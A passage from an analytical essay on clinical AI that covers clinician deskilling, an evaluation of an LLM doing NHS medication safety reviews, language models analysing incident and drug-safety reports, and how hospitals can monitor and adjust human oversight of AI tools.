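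The hospital should also ask whether anyone needs the skill in order to notice when the AI is wrong. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* that people must accept the loss of obsolete skills to benefit from technology, but that losing essential expertise is a problem if they remain accountable for work they no longer understand. For example, a nurse can forget how to calculate an infusion rate on paper but must still recognise a rate that is ten times too high.

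A skill can safely be lost if the answer to both questions is no. For finding polyps, the answer to the first is no, since most colonoscopies can wait a few days, but the answer to the second is yes as long as the AI misses growths that a doctor could see. Levartovsky and Kopylov give the example of serrated lesions, which can also lead to cancer and which AI may be worse at finding than ordinary adenomas. If future tools found everything that doctors find, this skill might also be safe to lose.

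Not every professional has to keep every skill. A large hospital might need only enough people with a given skill to cover each shift and teach it. It would have to keep track of who they are and make sure they keep practising without AI, because its results with AI would not show whether their number was falling.

### Ways of keeping skills

Besides later access to AI for trainees, Ong and colleagues propose minimum amounts of unaided work, regular benchmarking, simulated AI failures and unannounced periods without AI. All four have precedents outside medicine, but no trial appears to have shown that any of them keeps clinicians able to work without AI. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian study, told Lenharo in June 2026 that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now."

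The most obvious remedy is for professionals to do some of their work unaided. Airlines encourage pilots to fly manually on routine flights when the workload is low or the weather is good, and Bainbridge suggested letting plant operators take control for a short period in each shift. She also knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual.

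Taken at face value, the Polish study suggests that some AI-off days may not be enough to prevent deskilling. Its doctors did 648 of their 1,382 later colonoscopies without AI, far more unaided practice than any hospital is likely to require, and detection still fell. Doctors may also need feedback on their unaided work. A doctor who misses an adenoma on an AI-off day usually never finds out, and Bainbridge held that people build working knowledge only if they learn whether their actions succeeded.

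Working without AI also harms some patients if the AI helps. If the American gain of about 4 percentage points applied, a hospital that did 100 colonoscopies without AI would miss adenomas in about four patients in whom it would have found them with AI. For scans, the hospital can avoid most of this harm by running the AI in the background and showing its result after the professional has decided, which would also supply the missing feedback.

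Benchmarking means regularly testing professionals against a standard. The UK's screening programme for diabetic eye disease already tests its image graders this way, but Ong and colleagues note that few other doctors face such checks after their specialist examinations. Benchmarking can show who needs more practice, but it does not maintain a skill by itself. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing results with and without AI separately, because a combined figure could stay level while unaided performance fell.

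Simulation suits failures that are too rare or too dangerous to practise on patients. European rules require pilots to spend 48 hours in a simulator every three years. Medicine has some equivalents, such as drills in which eye surgeons rehearse a serious complication, but hospitals tend to run them irregularly. A drill for AI failure might have a pharmacy team work through a morning's prescriptions after the software has, without warning, stopped checking for drug interactions.

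Trainers cannot simulate a failure that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies for finding out what is wrong instead of a fixed response to each fault. This training need not be expensive, because people can learn how a process behaves from a very simple simulator and need a realistic one only to practise fast physical reactions. Most decisions that medical AI supports depend more on judgement than on reflexes, so written cases and old scans may be enough.

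An unannounced period without AI is a more demanding test, because staff cannot prepare for it. It might also change behaviour between tests, since a doctor who knows the AI could be switched off any day has a reason to keep searching properly. But by the time the test shows that someone can't cope, a patient may already have been harmed. A hospital should therefore start with decisions that a second person checks anyway, and store the AI's results so that they can be released if needed.

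A test of whether doctors can work without AI should make clear to them that the AI is off. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a system's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting the system, and thought that automatic systems should fail obviously. Secretly feeding doctors wrong answers tests whether they check the AI's output rather than whether they can work alone, and doing it too often could teach them to ignore good advice.

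### How many cases it takes to detect a loss

These practices are hard to evaluate because chance can easily hide or imitate a fall in skill. Suppose a hospital wants to detect a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, the size reported in Poland. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the number of colonoscopies it needs in each period for an 80% chance of detecting the fall is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

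Here p₁ and p₂ are the detection rates before and after, and 7.85 comes from the chosen threshold and the 80% chance. The result is 7.85 × (0.203 + 0.174) / 0.0036, or about 820 colonoscopies in each period.

An endoscopist doing ten unaided colonoscopies a month would need almost seven years to reach that number for each period. The 19 Polish endoscopists averaged 42 each before they started using AI. With so few, a doctor whose true detection rate was 28.4% could by chance record a rate from about 15% to 42%, so a bad quarter is very weak evidence that the doctor has lost skill.

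Hospitals therefore have to pool cases. Twenty endoscopists who each did ten unaided colonoscopies a month would reach 820 in about four months. But a pooled rate can hide differences between doctors. In Norway, three of the six experienced endoscopists got worse and three got better, which may have been chance or real changes that cancelled out.

Detecting a fall half as large, from 28.4% to 25.4%, would take about 3,400 colonoscopies in each period. Adding a comparison group without AI, which the Polish study lacked, would raise the total from 1,640 to about 6,600, with about 1,640 in each period for each group. Few hospitals could run studies this large alone, so they are better suited to a national registry such as the one behind the Norwegian trial.

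Test cases can measure individual skill better, because everyone judges the same images and the correct answers are known. However, people who know they are being tested may perform better than they do at work, as the breast radiologists studied by Evans and colleagues did. If AI has changed how carefully doctors search but not what they can see, a test could miss the problem entirely. A hospital would need pooled results from real unaided work to detect a change in habits, and test cases to identify which doctors had lost the skill itself.

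## AI in medication review, incident analysis and drug-safety monitoring

Medication review, incident analysis and drug-safety monitoring seldom have a test that can show whether an expert was right, as a biopsy eventually can for an endoscopist or a radiologist. Experts judge, often from incomplete records, whether a frail patient should stop a statin, why a dose went wrong on a busy ward or whether a drug caused a rash. Studies of AI in this work therefore mostly measure how far it agrees with experts, which makes it hard to show that either is better.

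### The NHS medication study

Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, looked in the records of 2.1 million adults in Cheshire and Merseyside, in north-west England, for a way to test the AI's work. They found that doctors changed a patient's medicines within three months about as often after a review that had found a problem (30.8%) as after one that had not (30.2%). The records could not show which patients had needed a change, so the researchers asked an experienced clinician to judge the AI's work patient by patient.

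The AI was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. It is much weaker than the best models of late 2026. It read each patient's coded diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and hospital stays in date order, but had no access to doctors' free-text notes and could not look anything up. It had to list any safety problems, decide whether they needed action and propose what to do.

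The clinician reviewed 277 patients and found that 206 had a problem that needed action. The model had flagged all 206, a sensitivity of 100%. It had correctly not flagged 59 of the other 71 patients, a specificity of 83.1%. But it was much worse at identifying what the problem was and what to do about it.

| | Patients |
|---|---|
| Clinician found a problem that needed action | 206 |
| Model flagged the patient | 206 |
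| Model also identified every problem correctly | 121 |
| Model also proposed the right action | 71 |

The model was completely right for 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%), including 59 it rightly left alone. Among the patients who had a problem, it was completely right for only 34%.

### Failures of fact and of context

Normand and colleagues counted 178 failures, of which only 25 were factual errors. For example, the model misidentified Monomil XL, a brand of the heart drug isosorbide mononitrate, in three different ways, once as an opioid. Looking up each drug in a standard reference would prevent such mistakes. The other 153 failures came from misjudging the patient's situation or how care works in practice.

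One of these patients was an 80-year-old woman with heart failure, kidney disease and severe frailty, who had stopped taking aspirin, a statin and two other types of heart medicine nine months earlier. The model treated each as an omission and recommended restarting all of them. Restarting them might have suited a younger, stronger patient, but the clinician thought stopping them had been appropriate end-of-life planning.

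Another woman, aged 56, had prescriptions for both 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg tablets of ramipril, a blood pressure drug, because her intended dose was 3.75 mg and no single tablet provides that. The model treated the prescriptions as duplicates and recommended stopping the smaller tablet, even though its instructions had explained that doctors often combine prescriptions in this way.

A third patient was taking the immunosuppressant methotrexate for a rheumatic disease, along with the painkiller naproxen. The model flagged that the two drugs can interact and recommended withholding the methotrexate. Stopping it could have caused a serious relapse, and the right step was to ask the specialist who had prescribed it. The instructions may be partly to blame, since they required a specific action and did not allow "refer to specialist" as an answer by itself. Normand and colleagues acknowledge that this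 may have made the model overconfident.

A better model would probably avoid some of these failures. One with better knowledge of tablet strengths, or that followed its instructions more reliably, would have recognised the ramipril dose. But no model can infer from coded data what an 80-year-old wants from her treatment. A health service that buys a stronger model without giving it access to clinical notes, or a way to request missing information, should expect such failures to continue.

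The clinician judged that 92% of the failures would have caused no harm or only mild harm if someone had carried out the recommendation unchecked. About 7.5% would have caused moderate harm, and one, which involved abruptly stopping a drug that controlled a patient's heart rate, could have caused severe harm. In total, about 14 failures among 277 patients could have caused at least moderate harm.

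### How far to trust the figures

The sample contained far more problems than a typical group of patients would, because 100 of the 300 people first selected met known criteria for hazardous prescribing and another 100 were chosen to be similarly complex. When Normand and colleagues reweighted the results to match the general adult population, specificity rose to 92.3%, but the reweighted figures are based on only 95 patients.

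The sensitivity of 100% deserves the most doubt, because a single reviewer judged each patient while seeing the model's output. If both the model and the reviewer missed a problem, the study counted the patient as having none. A reviewer has little reason to search when the model flags nothing, as with mammograms that an AI leaves unmarked.

The researchers tried to estimate how much the model's output had swayed the reviewer by running the model ten times on each patient. From the consistency of these runs, they calculated that an unbiased reviewer should have agreed with the model at most 87.8% of the time. The reviewer had agreed with it about whether action was needed in 95.7% of cases, and they took the gap as the minimum effect of anchoring. This reasoning is doubtful because an unbiased reviewer can agree with a model more often than its runs agree with each other. If each run is right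 94% of the time and the errors are random, two runs will agree only about 89% of the time, but a reviewer who is always right will agree with the model 94% of the time. The size of the anchoring effect is therefore unknown. Having the reviewer judge a sample of patients before seeing the output would give a better estimate.

The model was also inconsistent across the repeated runs. It gave the same answer again 96.4% of the time for patients it had flagged, but only 62.9% of the time for patients it had cleared. Many patients would therefore be flagged or cleared partly by chance.

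The study also didn't have pharmacists review the same patients without AI, so it can't show whether the model was better or worse than the people it might replace. Fixed rules, the usual automated alternative, also lack context. The clinician agreed with the prescribing criteria in only 51 of the 73 patients who met them, though most of the other 22 had a different problem.

### What is left for the pharmacist

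Suppose a service uses this model on 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have a problem that needs action. At the study's main rates, the model flags all 200 and 135 of the other 800, for a total of 335. At the reweighted specificity, it would flag about 262. If a full review takes 20 minutes, reviewing only the 335 flagged patients takes 112 hours, compared with 333 hours for all 1,000.

The model saves the pharmacist some reading, but the pharmacist still has to judge the treatment of every flagged patient. If the model fails as often as it did in the study, its output will be completely right for about 69 of the 335 flagged patients. About 131 others will have a real problem, but the model's description of it or the action it proposes will be at least partly wrong. The remaining 135 or so will have no problem that needs action. The pharmacist could accept about one recommendation in five unchanged,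 but can't tell which ones without reviewing every flagged patient.

A pharmacist should also review a random sample of the 665 unflagged patients' records from scratch. Even if the reviewer's judgements are correct, the study is compatible with a sensitivity of 98.2%, which would mean about four missed patients. Checking these records would also give the pharmacist practice without AI.

There could be far more flags than this example suggests. The reweighted results imply that about 42% of adults have a prescribing problem that needs action and that the model would flag 46% of adults, nearly a million people in this one region. The NHS already lacks the capacity to meet its targets for medication reviews. Normand and colleagues cite an estimate that preventable harm from medicines affects about 5% of patients, so many of the flags would concern problems that would not have hurt anyone. To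 be useful, the model would have to rank patients by urgency, and the study did not test how well it can do that.

Software could take some actions without a pharmacist, such as ordering a routine liver test that a patient on methotrexate has missed, since an unnecessary blood test does little harm. Decisions to start or stop a drug should stay with a professional who can talk to the patient. Patients on few medicines tend to have the least to gain from a review, so automating their reviews first may bring limited benefit, even though the model scored 0.83 out of 1 on patients with up to four medicines and 0.65 on those with 15 or more.

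### How an incident report becomes an action

In an invented example, a nurse reports that an infusion pump gave a patient ten times the intended dose of a painkiller, but that the patient recovered fully. Someone at the hospital first decides how urgent the report is and assigns it a category, such as "medication: wrong dose", so that the hospital can count similar events. An investigator then looks for the immediate cause, a misplaced decimal point, and for *contributing factors*, the conditions that made the mistake more likely. Here, the pump was new to the ward and accepted any dose, and the nurse was covering for an absent colleague. Finally, the hospital chooses an action and checks whether it works.

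How a hospital responds to an incident depends heavily on which contributing factors it knows about. If it knows only that a nurse misplaced a decimal point when entering a dose, it may send the nurse for retraining. If it also knows that the pump accepts any dose, it can set an upper limit, which protects patients from similar errors by anyone who uses the pump.

### Language models on incident reports

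Researchers in radiotherapy have tried AI on several of these steps. *Automated Triaging and Transfer Learning of Incident Learning Safety Reports* (Beidler, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) covers the first step, with a tool that picks out high-severity reports. The work used two sets of reports labelled by experts, one of 7,094 and one of 571. The aim is sensible because reading every report takes experts a lot of time, but the tool's value depends on what "severity" means in its training data. If the labels reflect the harm that occurred, the tool would rank the infusion pump report near the bottom, because the patient was lucky.

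In *Quantitative Risk Assessment in Radiation Oncology via LLM-Powered Root Cause Analysis*, Wang, Najad-Davarani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label 254 incident reports from one institution with the step of treatment where each incident happened and the factors that contributed to it. They then searched the labels for patterns. For example, 92% of the reports labelled with the planning stage before treatment were also labelled with "procedural" factors.

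The paper describes the method as more objective than traditional ones and concludes that strengthening high-risk steps and fixing systemic failures are the most effective ways to improve safety. The results don't support that conclusion, because the study analysed past incidents and did not test any changes. The step at which an incident occurred was also a very weak predictor of its severity (a pseudo-R² of 0.033, where 0 means no explanatory power). Even the link with procedural factors could result from how the model labels incidents. If it labels nearly all of them procedural, that label will appear alongside every step of treatment.

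The patterns are therefore only as good as the labels. Denecke and Paula (2025) checked labels of this kind by hand in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Analysing Safety Risks in Healthcare Incident Reports*. They had Gemma-2, a fairly small open-weight model, analyse 10,063 reports from Switzerland's national incident database, then assessed 100 of the results. The model correctly identified the event in 92% of them, the cause in 84% and the contributing factors in 72%. Its errors on contributing factors came from inventing them or adding its own interpretation.

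These figures don't show how often the model got all three right for the same report. That share can't have been more than 72%, and it could have been as low as 48% if the errors fell on different reports. As in the NHS study, the AI was good at identifying what happened but much less reliable at identifying what an expert would need to know to act on it.

A likely reason is that reports often leave out the contributing factors. A nurse will describe an overdose but may not mention that a colleague was absent, because everyone on the ward already knows. A model that has to name a factor then supplies a plausible one. An investigator reading the same report also lacks this information, but can phone the ward and ask.

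*Is LLM a reliable risk detector?* describes a test of five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 573 incidents involving electronic medical records that people had already analysed. The best models accurately extracted more than half of the risk factors. These models are old by late-2026 standards. Newer ones probably miss and invent fewer risk factors, but they still can't extract factors that nobody recorded.

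How much these errors matter depends on what the analysis is for. A hospital that only wants to know which kinds of incident are most common can tolerate many random errors, since they largely cancel out over thousands of reports. But if the model consistently labels unclear reports "poor communication", the hospital would misdirect its money to communication training. In the analysis of a single serious incident, one invented contributing factor could lead to the wrong action.

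A simple safeguard would be to have the model quote the sentence that supports each contributing factor and mark any factor without one as a guess. The investigator could then check the quotations quickly and ask the ward about the guesses. For serious incidents, the investigator should write a first account before seeing the model's, to avoid anchoring on a plausible story.

### If investigators stop reading the reports

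Supporters of automation point out that hospitals already collect far more incident reports than they learn from. In AI Sweden's *Large language models to analyze healthcare incidents* (2026), Anders Krifors, the chief medical officer at Västerås Hospital, calls the reports "a goldmine of information". His region, Västmanland, is working with others, including Västra Götaland and Skåne, on using language models to analyse them. If nobody would otherwise read most reports carefully, even a model that gets a quarter of the contributing factors wrong could be an improvement.

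Nobody appears to have measured what a hospital loses when its investigators stop reading incident reports, but some losses are predictable. A model that sorts reports into fixed categories will put a new kind of hazard into an old category, whereas an experienced reader may notice that something seems odd. Investigators also learn from routine reports how work is really done on each ward, and they need that knowledge when a serious incident occurs. As Bainbridge argued of plant operators, people who step in only for the hardest cases get little practice on ordinary ones. Staff may also report less if they believe that only software will read their reports.

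Reading a random sample would preserve some of this knowledge and show how often the model is wrong, but it is a poor way to find rare hazards. If 5 of 10,000 reports describe the same new fault, an investigator who reads 500 at random has a 23% chance of seeing at least one of them. The hospital should therefore also send investigators the reports that are hard for the model to classify, and all reports of serious harm or a narrow escape from it.

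For now, people should still handle the last step, choosing an action, because it involves finding out what is practical on the ward, deciding what to spend and persuading staff to work differently. A language model can suggest options, but these studies tested only how well models read reports.

### Dividing the work in drug-safety monitoring

Drug-safety assessors also work from written reports, but they handle far more of them, and the work involves more separate steps. Before anyone can judge whether a drug caused a reaction, someone may have to translate the report, enter its details in a database, remove personal data, code the drug and the reaction, and check for duplicates.

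CIOMS's December 2025 report divides this work mainly by how much clinical judgement each step needs. It therefore favours automating redaction and coding but keeping people involved in judging causes, where even experts often disagree about whether the evidence is sufficient.

Several examples in the report show how organisations have divided the work in practice or in pilot projects.

| Task | Result | Human check |
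|---|---|---|
| Extracting details from documents (GPT-4) | 2.4 corrections for every 69.4 items, about 20 minutes saved per case | Every case |
| Translating reports into English | Fewer than 10% of translations need correction | Every translation |
| Finding duplicates | Screens about 8,000 new reports a day | Only some results |
| Judging causality | Finds 90% of the cases that experts judged causal | An expert makes the final decision |

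In the first example, GPT-4 got about 97% of the items right but still averaged 2.4 errors per case. If those errors were spread at random, only about one case in 11 would have none, so the human check is essential. The process was still 39% faster with that check included, though this is a rough estimate because only four professionals took part.

The translation project used BLEU, a standard score for how closely the wording matches a human translation. The score can be high even when a translation contains a dangerous error. If a translation drops the word "not" from "the patient had not taken the drug before", nearly all of the wording still matches but the meaning is reversed. The company still has people check every translation, though it is considering checking only samples.

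Coding needs a different kind of test because a model's errors may be concentrated in one type of reaction. Suppose a database receives 40 reports of a rare liver reaction to a new drug. If human coders make mistakes in 5% of reports at random, they will code about 38 of the 40 correctly and the signal will remain visible. A model that errs in only 1% of all reports could miscode all 40 if it always confuses this reaction with a more common one. An organisation that automates coding should therefore test it separately on rare and serious reactions. CIOMS recommends adding more examples of rare events to test sets and checking results for subgroups as well as overall.

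### Why causality stays with experts

A pharmaceutical company built the tool for judging causality by training a statistical model on 50,000 past cases, then tested it on 20,000 others. The tool found 90% of the drug-reaction pairs that the company's experts had judged to be causally linked, and 78% of the links it reported matched the experts' judgements. If the experts had judged 300 of 1,000 pairs to be linked, the tool would find 270 of them, miss 30 and report about 77 that the experts had rejected.

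As with sepsis, scoring the tool against the experts' own decisions can't show whether the tool or the experts judge better, and some of the tool's 77 additional links may have been real. The evidence also comes from a much older kind of model than those available in late 2026, and only from reports collected through organised programmes after a drug is on the market.

The case for keeping experts on causality rests largely on the stakes and the difficulty of finding errors. CIOMS warns in *Working Group XIV*, its description of the group behind the report, that automation aimed only at efficiency and financial targets could remove the value that people add. It sees collecting data specifically to judge causes in individual cases as a unique strength of drug-safety monitoring. If assessors no longer examine cases closely, nobody will think to ask a reporting doctor whether the rash came back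 when the patient took the drug again, and a wrong judgement may go unnoticed for years.

According to the report, this division may not be permanent, because AI could eventually develop refined medical judgement, and human oversight may become less relevant where AI reviews data better than people do. Before letting AI judge causality, an organisation would need a test that doesn't depend on its own experts' past opinions. One option would be to take old reports about drugs whose suspected side effects later studies confirmed or ruled out, and compare how well the AI and the experts judged them from the information available at the time. The AI should not have learned the answers in training, which is hard to guarantee for well-known drugs.

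### Processes without human oversight

CIOMS starts from the principle that people should always oversee AI to some extent. An organisation that wants to run a process with nobody in or on the loop has to justify this with a risk assessment and put safeguards in place. The assessment should consider the AI's influence and the consequences of a wrong decision, as in the FDA's matrix, but also how likely errors are and whether anyone would detect them. The organisation also needs a plan for continuing the work if the AI fails.

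Redacting reports needs little judgement but can still carry a serious risk. If the software leaves a patient's name in a report and the organisation shares it, nobody can fully undo the disclosure. Checking a sample afterwards would reveal how often this happens but would not protect those patients. The organisation could instead run a second, independent model before sharing anything and have a person check every report that the two redact differently.

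The duplicate finder is the hardest example in the table to reconcile with the principle. A regulatory agency uses it on a database of more than 30 million reports, far too many for people to confirm each result. Medical reviewers can correct its results when they study a particular group of cases, but they do not review suspected duplicates before the agency excludes them from its statistical search for signals. According to the report, the agency does not yet have a solid plan for checking quality, though it intends to run periodic audits.

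The tool performed better than the agency's earlier methods. An occasional missed duplicate does little harm, but wrongly merging separate reports is more worrying because it makes a signal look weaker. This could happen when many similar people receive the same vaccine on the same day and report the same reaction. The agency could check a random sample of merged reports, plus extra ones from mass vaccination campaigns. If reviewers found no mistakes in 200 merges, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, but the agency would know that errors were not common.

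### A smaller and less experienced workforce

CIOMS expects drug-safety organisations to need fewer people as AI takes over repetitive work. It warns that some roles may become obsolete and that the workforce may become less diverse and less experienced, much as happens when companies move work offshore. Staff may worry about their jobs and may think it unfair that a model trained on their past decisions is replacing them. CIOMS also expects new work in testing and overseeing AI, and expects staff to have more time for scientifically difficult cases.

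The forecast conflicts with the recommendation to keep experts assessing causality. Assessors have traditionally learned to recognise unusual cases by handling many ordinary ones, which organisations will automate first. The result could be never-skilling, where new assessors never develop this ability. The problem might take years to appear because experienced staff would still be making the difficult decisions.

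The report recommends structured training and career paths, including courses on the limits of AI and on questioning its output. Courses alone probably won't replace the practice that routine cases provide. Trainees could code and assess a set number of reports by themselves each week, then compare their answers with the AI's and discuss the differences with a senior assessor. This would take up some of the time that automation saves, so an organisation should budget for it before deciding how many assessors it can do without.

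## Monitoring after introduction and changing the division of work

An organisation uses tests it ran before introducing the tool to decide how many assessors or pharmacists it can do without. Those results go out of date when the vendor updates the model, the mix of patients changes, or reviewers begin to check less carefully after a few months. The organisation therefore has to keep measuring results once the tool is in use, and decide in advance what it will do if they get worse.

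### What to record

Five measures cover most of what a hospital needs to know: how often the AI is wrong, how often professionals catch its errors, how often they wrongly override it, how long each review takes, and how often patients are harmed. The software should store the AI's output, the model version and the professional's final decision for every case. Without the version, the hospital can't tell later whether an update caused a rise in errors.

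Time per review is the easiest measure to collect, because software can record it without anyone judging who was right. It can also give the earliest warning. If the median review time drops from 90 seconds to 30 over three months while the mix of cases stays the same, reviewers have probably stopped checking something, and the hospital may find out what they are missing before a patient is harmed. A long review is weaker evidence of careful reading, because the reviewer may have left the window open during a phone call. Duke Health AI Evaluation & Governance Program's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists time to assess outputs as one of four conditions for effective oversight. A manager has to ask staff about the other three, which are knowledge of the system, authority to challenge it and a practical ability to intervene.

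Counts of harm mean little unless the hospital divides them by how often staff used the tool. A tool with six harmful events in 20,000 uses has a rate of 0.3 per 1,000, while a tool with only three events in 2,000 uses has a rate of 1.5 per 1,000, which is five times as high. The hospital should also count near misses, because they are more common than injuries and show the same weaknesses.

### Why the override rate misleads

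The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of the AI's outputs that professionals change. In a hypothetical example, two wards use the same tool, and each receives 1,000 outputs, 50 of which are wrong.

| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs overridden | 20 | 60 |
| Overridden rightly | 15 | 25 |
| Overridden wrongly | 5 | 35 |
| AI errors left uncorrected | 35 | 25 |
| Total errors after review | 40 | 60 |
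| Catch rate | 30% | 50% |
| Wrongful override rate | 0.5% | 3.7% |

Ward A's review cuts the errors from 50 to 40, while Ward B's raises them to 60. A manager who saw only the override rates, 2% and 6%, might praise Ward B for its vigilance and suspect Ward A of approving outputs without checking them. The catch rate alone would mislead the manager in the same way, because Ward B catches more of the AI's errors. A low override rate doesn't prove that review works either. A third ward could override 20 outputs, as Ward A does, but be right about only 5 of them and end up with 60 errors.

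Staff in Ward B leave 10 fewer AI errors uncorrected than staff in Ward A, but they wrongly override the AI 30 more times. Ward B is still safer if an uncorrected AI error is more than three times as bad as a wrongful override. The hospital therefore has to record what each error of either kind did, or could have done, to the patient.

It also has to find out which outputs were wrong, which is much harder for outputs the professional accepted. An expert can re-examine all 20 of Ward A's overrides in an afternoon, but would need weeks to re-examine the 980 accepted outputs. Suppose the expert checks a random 200 of those and finds 7 errors. The 980 could then plausibly contain anywhere from about 17 to 69 errors, which puts Ward A's catch rate between roughly 18% and 47%.

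### Estimating the catch rate with planted errors

A hospital can avoid much of this searching by planting errors, because it then knows which outputs are wrong. CIOMS suggests giving staff simulated false outputs in a training environment to counter automation bias and complacency, and the same exercise can measure the share of errors that staff catch.

To test whether reviewers catch the AI's errors, the hospital loads past cases with known answers into a copy of the system that cannot affect patients, and replaces some of the AI's correct outputs with wrong ones. Errors the tool has actually made work best, because invented ones may be too obvious or unlike anything the tool would produce. The errors should include missing flags as well as false ones, because reviewers find missing flags harder to notice. Most outputs should stay correct so that a reviewer cannot score well by rejecting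 everything.

If reviewers catch 42 of 60 planted errors, their estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 58% to 82%. Narrowing the interval to five percentage points either side would take about 320 planted errors. Sixty errors are also far too few to judge individual reviewers. If ten reviewers saw six errors each, one who caught four could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 30% to 90%. If all ten saw the same six errors, the result would depend heavily on which six the hospital picked, so the 58% to 82% interval would understate the uncertainty.

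At a realistic error rate of 5%, the 60 errors would have to be spread across 1,200 cases, which would take 40 hours to review at two minutes each. Most hospitals will use a higher proportion of errors to save time. The resulting catch rate will probably overstate how many errors reviewers catch in routine work, because people miss more errors when errors are rare (the low prevalence effect).

### Planting errors in live work

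Planting errors in live work would give a more realistic figure, because reviewers would be as busy and unsuspecting as usual. Airports do something similar with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and then displays a notice that it was a test. Evans and colleagues used this approach in medicine with old mammograms.

The main ethical objection to planting errors is that one could reach a patient. At a catch rate of 70%, reviewers would miss 18 of the 60 planted errors, so the hospital could not count on them to stop every one. The patient would bear this risk without agreeing to it or benefiting from it, which is reason enough never to put a false output into a real patient's case.

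Using fictitious patients avoids most of the danger, provided the software blocks any order, message or referral that a reviewer makes for them. Sixty fictitious cases still take two hours that reviewers would have spent on real patients, which could matter in an emergency department but hardly at all in a routine screening queue.

Staff may also object to managers deceiving them. The hospital can tell reviewers that the queue will sometimes contain tests, but not when, show them the answer straight after each one, and promise not to discipline anyone over the results. Reviewers who expect tests may check more carefully, which makes the measurement less accurate but is good for patients. The tests should stay rare, or reviewers may dismiss a real alarming output as another test.

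### Reducing human checks in stages

CIOMS describes how to change the division of work between people and AI gradually. At first, people review a high proportion of the AI's outputs. As confidence grows, the organisation using the AI can check less often, check fewer outputs or check them in less depth. It bases each reduction on indicators fixed in advance and on experts' examination of sample outputs, and it documents the criteria for both relaxing and tightening the checks.

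If performance slips, people go back to reviewing more outputs, or all of them, until the results are within the limits again. The extra checks can target the fault. For example, if software that sorts side-effect reports into serious and non-serious starts to miss some serious ones, people review every report it classified as non-serious until they understand the problem. The organisation can also retrain the model on recent or difficult cases. If none of this works at a reasonable cost, the organisation retires the system.

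Lighter checks take longer to reveal a problem. Suppose an AI processes 100 low-risk prescription renewals a day, of which 2% are wrong, and pharmacists check a random 10 a day. In a month they check 300 and expect to find 6 errors. The hospital decides to restore full review if they find 12 or more. If the AI's error rate triples to 6%, pharmacists have about a 95% chance of finding at least 12 errors by the end of the month. By then the AI will have produced about 120 more wrong outputs than usual, about 108 of which will have gone unreviewed. A monthly sample therefore suits decisions where errors do little harm or the hospital can still correct them a month later.

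If nothing has changed, the same rule has about a 2% chance of triggering in any month, or about 20% over a year. A false alarm means some unnecessary reviewing for the pharmacists, which is usually worth it to catch a real decline.

Restoring full review also adds 4.5 hours of work a day if each of the other 90 daily renewals takes three minutes to check. A hospital that has cut its pharmacy team to match the lighter checks can't carry out its own rule, so hospitals should keep enough staff for full review or arrange to borrow them.

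### When the model changes

A new version of the model is in some respects a new tool, even if the screen looks the same. CIOMS recommends focusing checks on what has changed, for example by having the organisation run a stored set of inputs with known outputs after every change. These tests are quick to run, but they can only reveal the kinds of failure that someone thought to include. For planned changes, regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom have described a "predetermined change control plan" for AI in medical devices, in which the manufacturer sets out what it intends to change, how it will test the change and what the risks are.

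Hospitals also need to know when a vendor updates the AI. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, guidance from the Joint Commission (the main accreditor of US hospitals) and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), advises hospitals to set up channels through which vendors report changes that might call for an unplanned check.

An update that improves the AI is also a reason to measure the reviewers again, because the break-even ratio rises as the AI's error rate falls. Suppose an update cuts the AI's errors in the two invented wards from 50 to 20 per 1,000 and the reviewers behave as before. Ward A would catch 6 of the 20 errors and add about 5, leaving 19, so its review would barely be worth the time. Ward B would catch 10 and add about 36, leaving 46, more than twice as many as the AI would make alone.

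### Rules for widening, narrowing or withdrawing the AI's role

A hospital should write its rules before launch, because a manager who has already reassigned the reviewers will be tempted to explain away a bad month. For the tool that renews low-risk prescriptions, the rules might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| What happens | What the hospital does |
|---|---|
| Over three months of full review, at most 2% of outputs are wrong and no error could have caused serious harm | Pharmacists check a random 10% |
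| A monthly sample of 300 contains 12 or more errors | Pharmacists review every output again from that day |
| More than 4% of outputs are wrong for one group, such as patients with kidney disease | Pharmacists review every output for that group |
| A wrong output causes serious harm | Pharmacists review every output until investigators know the cause |
| The vendor changes the model | The hospital runs its stored test cases, then pharmacists review the next 500 outputs |
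| Two attempts to fix a fault fail, or checking takes longer than doing the work without the AI | The hospital withdraws the tool |

The first rule requires far more evidence than Utah's 250 renewals. Three months of full review would cover about 9,000 outputs, and if none contained a potentially serious error, the true rate of such errors would probably be below one in 3,000.

Widening the AI's role should be harder than narrowing it. A single pharmacist who sees something alarming should be able to restore full review, whereas a reduction in review can wait for a committee to examine the figures. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, similarly recommend that the hospital set safety thresholds before launch, plan how to pause or disable the tool, and name who will make the final decision.

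Results like Ward B's need a different response, since the reviewers are causing the additional errors. Before removing the reviewers, the hospital should look at what the 35 wrongful overrides have in common. If most involve one type of case, a short course or a narrower reviewing task may solve the problem. If they have nothing in common and the errors are about equally harmful, patients would be safer if the AI's outputs took effect without review. Someone would still have to examine a random sample of the outputs, because the hospital would otherwise lose its only regular source of information about the AI's errors.

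### Plans for AI outages

Joyce and colleagues recommend a substitute workflow for each clinical AI tool, so that taking it offline doesn't disrupt care. CIOMS recommends including AI in the organisation's business continuity plan, especially in critical processes, and covering declining performance as well as complete failure. A tool that keeps running on yesterday's laboratory results is more dangerous than one that fails completely, because the problem is less obvious. The plan should therefore state who can switch the tool off and how staff will know that it is off.

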